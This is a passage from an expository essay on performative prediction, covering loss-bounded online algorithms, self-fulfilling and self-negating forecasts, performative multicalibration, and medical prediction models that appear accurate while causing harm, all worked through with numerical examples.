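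Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, raise a related objection. They first reject the idea that hunger would drive people out of a dark room, because their growing hunger is easy to predict. They accept that people would leave if they predicted that they don't linger in dark rooms, but object that the same kind of prediction could explain any behaviour. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

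They compare this with Noam Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner held that rewards explain behaviour, and said that people who talk to themselves reward themselves by doing so. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) responds that minimizing prediction errors over the long term makes an agent curious, so it leaves the dark room. Sun and Firestone had already argued that this doesn't explain everything, since people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, suggests that the brain gives special weight to some predictions about the body from birth, and comes to give weight to others through habit or the influence of other people. Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes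 this answer as a bias towards optimism, in which people predict full stomachs and then act to make the prediction come true.

Minimizing the loss doesn't determine which cases a system should handle. An engineer can decide that, but a theory of the mind has to explain where such expectations come from.

### Testing the remedies

The cheapest precaution is to put a ceiling on λ. The proof of the upper bound doesn't require λ to rise, so it still works if the engineer discards any increase above the ceiling. The equation for the total loss then becomes an inequality:

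total loss ≤ εT + (λ(1) − λ(T+1)) / η

With a ceiling of 0.10 on λ, the tax program's error rate on complicated questions can't exceed 10 percent, whatever the mix or order of questions. The average loss may stay below its target, which is harmless here. But the ceiling protects people only while the risk at each λ stays the same. If a new tax law makes complicated questions harder, the error rate at λ = 0.10 might rise to 30 percent.

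The program could have a separate bound for each type of question, using one λ for complicated questions, with a target of 0.10, and another for simple ones. Simple questions would then not make it bolder on complicated ones. However, the slack in the bound for complicated questions would depend only on how many of them there are. If the bound allows 11 extra losses, this adds 0.022 to the permitted error rate over 500 complicated questions, but 0.11 over 100. The guarantee therefore weakens as complicated questions become rarer, and it is empty if there are none.

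The types must also depend on facts the program can't influence. Otherwise the program could meet the target by classifying some simple questions as complicated. Even with fixed types, the hardest of the complicated questions may be the first to disappear.

Suppose the engineer scores the program on a fixed reference mix, always giving each question type half of the total weight, as in the original mix. When 90 percent of questions are simple and the program gets all the simple ones right but half of the complicated ones wrong, its score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, five times the target.

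The engineer can make the online method target this score by multiplying each change in λ by the question type's reference share divided by its actual share. The multiplier is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for complicated questions and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for simple ones. The error rate on complicated questions then settles at 0.10 again, but a single mistake on one lowers λ by 0.475 instead of 0.095, which makes the program's behaviour more erratic. Using the score also requires assuming that the people who still ask complicated questions are similar to those who left, and the score can't be calculated if nobody asks complicated questions.

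One remedy is to require a minimum amount of useful work. If at least 40 percent of the questions the program answers have to be complicated, a target of 0.05 for the overall error rate limits the error rate on complicated questions to 0.05/0.4 = 12.5 percent. For a robot, the requirement could be a minimum number of arrivals per hour. It should be based on something people want, since a robot could meet a minimum speed by driving in circles.

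Requiring a minimum amount of work can remove the safe fallback that the loss bound depends on. A robot that has to keep moving can't always wait for a crowd to pass, so someone has to show that it can do enough work at an acceptable loss. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest choosing the most useful decision whose predicted loss is at most λ, but they don't guarantee usefulness. Simulations by Guo and colleagues are more encouraging: in the main comparison, their robot reached its destination in at least 80 percent of runs and collided in at most 10 percent, in every type of crowd they tried.

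**Reporting changes in the mix separately.** An unchanged average can result from two changes that cancel out. For the tax program, they are

effect of the new mix = (0.1 − 0.5) × 0.10 = −0.04

effect of worse answers = 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.10) = +0.04

The report should state the order of the calculation, because changing the error rate first would give effects of +0.20 and −0.20. Either way, a reader can see that answers to complicated questions have gotten worse.

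Guo and colleagues prove a bound for their robot that uses similar accounting. The share of rounds in which the robot gets too close to someone is at most the sum of the target, a shrinking term, and the share of rounds in which the robot lost track of a pedestrian or had no action that passed its safety check. With a target of 0.10 and no approved action in 30 percent of rounds, the limit is at least 0.40. Difficult rounds therefore raise the limit rather than being hidden in the average. But standing still can pass the safety check, so the bound doesn't require the robot to go anywhere.

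A change in the mix of cases doesn't prove that the system caused it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how the requests people send to language models drift from those used in training. People's habits differ by time, place and user group, so some drift would occur even without the system's influence. To find out how much a system contributes, its owner could introduce it in randomly chosen towns and compare the mix of cases there with the mix elsewhere.

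### When fewer hard cases is the goal

Some systems are supposed to make hard situations rarer. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the collisions don't happen. The hospital readmission models have a similar purpose.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views of such effects, one that they can be beneficial and the other that they should be counteracted. They cite Khosrowi, who finds neither view satisfactory because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may mean giving up real benefits.

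The owner can't tell from the mix of cases alone whether the program prevented difficult cases or excluded them. Suppose the tax program's complicated questions fall from 500 to 100 in every 1,000. The program may have helped 400 people simplify their finances, so they now ask simple questions, or 400 people may have given up and been replaced by others with simple questions. To find out, the owner would have to follow the original 1,000 people, including those who left.

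If the program did help them and its error rate on complicated questions stays at 10 percent, wrong answers fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000. The score on a fixed reference mix doesn't reflect this improvement, because it stays at 0.05. The ordinary online update cancels the improvement by raising λ until the program again gives 50 wrong answers per 1,000, now spread over only 100 complicated questions. To prevent this, the engineer has to keep a ceiling on λ or lower the target from 0.05 to 0.01.

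## Predictions that come true because they were made

A forecast is self-fulfilling if making it causes what it predicts. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Other forecasts are self-negating, meaning that they prevent what they predict, as a successful collision warning does.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani explain in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this belief came from an infinite regress. A forecaster publishes a number, and people's reaction to it makes it wrong. The forecaster then publishes a number that allows for the reaction, but people react to the new number too.

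### One curve and one diagonal

Grunberg and Modigliani had answered Morgenstern in 1954, as had Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts. A traffic forecast can illustrate their answer. Suppose a radio station announces the share P of drivers who will take a bridge tomorrow instead of a tunnel. Drivers avoid the route they expect to be crowded, so the actual share R(P) falls as P rises:

R(P) = 1.1 − 1.2P, for P between 0.1 and 0.9

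Below that range R stays at 0.98, and above it R stays at 0.02.

R can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the forecast P along the bottom and the actual share up the side. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two shares are equal there. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the curve can't be below the diagonal at P = 0 or above it at P = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and this one does so at 50 percent. The 1954 proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once.

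A correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. If the station announces 60 percent on the first day and the previous day's actual share on every later day, the actual shares on the first four days are 38, 64, 33 and 71 percent, and the swings grow until the share alternates between 2 and 98 percent. Grunberg and Modigliani call it a tempting mistake to read their theorem as a claim about such a series of corrections. A station that knows the curve can announce the correct forecast, 50 percent, on the first day.

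Knowing the curve is much harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how much people believe the forecast, since their belief changes R. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The drivers are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. With trackers the curve can meet the diagonal more than once, so forecasts that everybody will withdraw their money and that nobody will can both be correct.

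The curve may also jump over the diagonal. In a 1998 letter, John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete choices. The resulting error is tiny with 10,000 drivers who react gradually, but it can be large if many people react at the same cutoff. The information behind a forecast can also cause problems. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) proved that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

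### Forecasting without knowing the curve

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* drops the requirements that the curve be known and continuous. One of its motivating cases is a school where counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 60 percent, and that 70 percent of students graduate with extra attention and 50 percent without it. Any forecast below 60 percent is then too low, and any forecast of 60 percent or more is too high. But if the school tosses a coin for each student to choose between announcing 59.9 and 60 percent, its average forecast is 59.95 percent and 60 percent of students graduate.

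To define accuracy for such a forecaster, let x be a student's file, p the forecast, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise. A test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1. The forecaster is performatively multicalibrated for a list of tests if every test on the list satisfies

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ a small tolerance

where the outcomes are the ones that the forecasts bring about. A test that always equals 1 compares the average forecast with the overall graduation rate, which is all that the 1954 proofs aimed to match. A test that equals 1 for students from poor families and 0 for others makes the same comparison within that group. Tests can also depend on the forecast, to check whether high forecasts are less accurate than low ones.

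An existing online algorithm called K29 can pass such tests. For each new student, it considers every possible forecast p and computes

S(p) = sum over earlier students of similarity × (outcome − forecast)

Two cases are similar if the tests have similar values in them. Formally, the similarity is the sum, over all tests, of the product of the test's values in the two cases. If S(p) is positive, forecasts in similar cases have been too low. The algorithm announces 1 if S(1) is at least zero, and 0 if S(0) is at most zero. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm announces a forecast where S is zero.

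Whatever the student then does, the new error can't reinforce the accumulated ones. If we treat the m tests' total errors as the coordinates of a vector, its squared length grows by at most m per round, so no test's total error can exceed √(mT) after T rounds.

This argument also needs a continuous curve, but the curve is S, which the school computes from its own records. S is continuous if the tests are continuous in p. The students' reactions can jump anywhere, and the school doesn't need to know where.

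To turn the algorithm into a single predictor, the school runs it on n students and keeps all n forecasting rules it used along the way. For each later student, it picks one of these rules at random. If outcomes depend only on a student's own file and forecast, the mixture's expected error on any test is the average of the n rules' expected errors. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which linked realized loss to conditional risk, links this average to the errors in the record. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test's error is at most

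√(m/n) + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n)

This is about 0.021 for 100 tests, a million students and 95 percent confidence. The guarantee fails if students also react to one another's forecasts.

Continuous tests can still miss large errors. At the school that tosses coins, 70 percent of the students with a forecast of 59.9 percent graduate, compared with 50 percent of those with a forecast of 60. A test that switches from 1 to 0 at the cutoff would reveal these errors immediately, but one that changes gradually barely distinguishes the two forecasts.

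### Calibrated forecasts with the largest possible loss

Suppose an analyst announces the probability of a run on each of many banks, and depositors trust the analyst so much that a run happens with exactly the announced probability. Every forecast is then calibrated. If the forecast is 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 whether or not a run happens. A forecast of 1 makes a run certain, and the squared loss is 0. A forecast of 0 has the same loss, but there is no run and the bank survives.

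*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can pass every continuous test and still have the worst possible performative risk, which is the expected loss on the outcomes that the forecasts produce. In its example, the probability of the event is

p + 0.01, if the forecast p is at most 0.5

p − 0.01, if p is above 0.5

A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes all continuous tests, within any chosen tolerance, if the two numbers are close enough. The forecaster's squared loss is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast has a higher loss. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give a loss of only 0.01.

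The forecaster's own data don't reveal this. The same work proves that, for yes-or-no events, a multicalibrated forecaster is performatively stable under squared loss if the list of tests includes suitable tests for each rival. A forecast of 1 therefore looks very bad on the coin-flip outcomes, although publishing it would have produced quite different outcomes.

A long-run bound on squared loss has a different weakness. If the target for average loss is 0.05, the bank analyst can't meet it by always announcing a probability of 0.5, but can meet it by announcing that a run is certain at every bank. Every bank then suffers a run, so the average loss is zero.

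### A cancer model that improves as patients die

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

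Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the new policy makes patients with worse predicted outcomes die more often.

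Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes than before. They study two groups of patients whose sizes don't change. The old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only one group. If the new policy treats the group with the better outlook and treatment never makes anyone's chances worse, the model is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the old policy treated everyone and the group that loses treatment was benefiting from it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past data.

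A falling AUC can be good news. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 40 percent risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10 percent risk. Doctors give the first group a new drug that lowers its risk to 15 percent. This prevents 25 heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it. Under the conditions that van Amsterdam and colleagues set, a change in AUC has these meanings:

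| Patients the new policy treats | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so the simulations don't show how often this happens in hospitals. The concern is still practical because they found that US and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance.

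Checking calibration would reveal a change in the cancer example, since the model predicts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in their setting can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no treatment that matters. But if the centre retrains the model, the check no longer reveals a problem, because the new model predicts 20 percent survival, the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy, and 20 percent survive.

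### Deaths that seem to confirm a forecast

Even when doctors correctly predict every death, their records may not show whether the predictions changed who died. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose a model gives 100 patients no chance of survival, doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, and all die. The records contain 100 correct predictions whether treatment would have saved 30 of the patients or none. The predictions were transformative for 30 patients and operative for 70 in the first case, and operative for all 100 in the second.

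*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This reduces false confirmation, but it can't supply the missing outcomes if every doctor follows the model. A rule can then stay in use after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates their blood if their predicted survival is below 10 percent. The machines might improve enough to save some of these patients, but a hospital that strictly followed the rule would never find out.

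### Is the loss to blame?

One natural reply is that these examples use the wrong loss, and that if people care about survival, the loss should count deaths. In the cancer example, suppose the centre predicts that a patient will live whenever the original model gives a survival probability above 50 percent. Withdrawing radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours reduces the share of wrong predictions from 0.40 to 0.30, but raises the share of deaths from 0.50 to 0.60. Only the new policy meets a bound of 0.30 on wrong predictions, and only the old policy meets a bound of 0.50 on deaths.

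The reply is right about these policies, but the centre still has to know what target is achievable. With a target of 0.60, the harmful policy also satisfies the bound on deaths. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would lead to 100 deaths, the same number as treating everyone, with half as much radiotherapy. The centre can't learn this from its records under the new policy, because they include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

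When the system's only action is to publish a forecast, a loss based on outcomes can also reward false forecasts. Suppose depositors trust the bank analyst less, so that a forecast of P makes the probability of a run 0.1 + 0.5P. The only accurate forecast is then 20 percent. An analyst judged by the number of runs would announce 0, which halves the probability of a run to 10 percent. This works only while depositors believe the analyst, and they may stop once banks with a forecast of 0 start to fail, which is the loss of credibility that worried Khosrowi. An analyst judged by squared loss would also prefer a false forecast, because the expected loss is 0.16 for a forecast of 20 percent and 0.10 for a forecast of 0.
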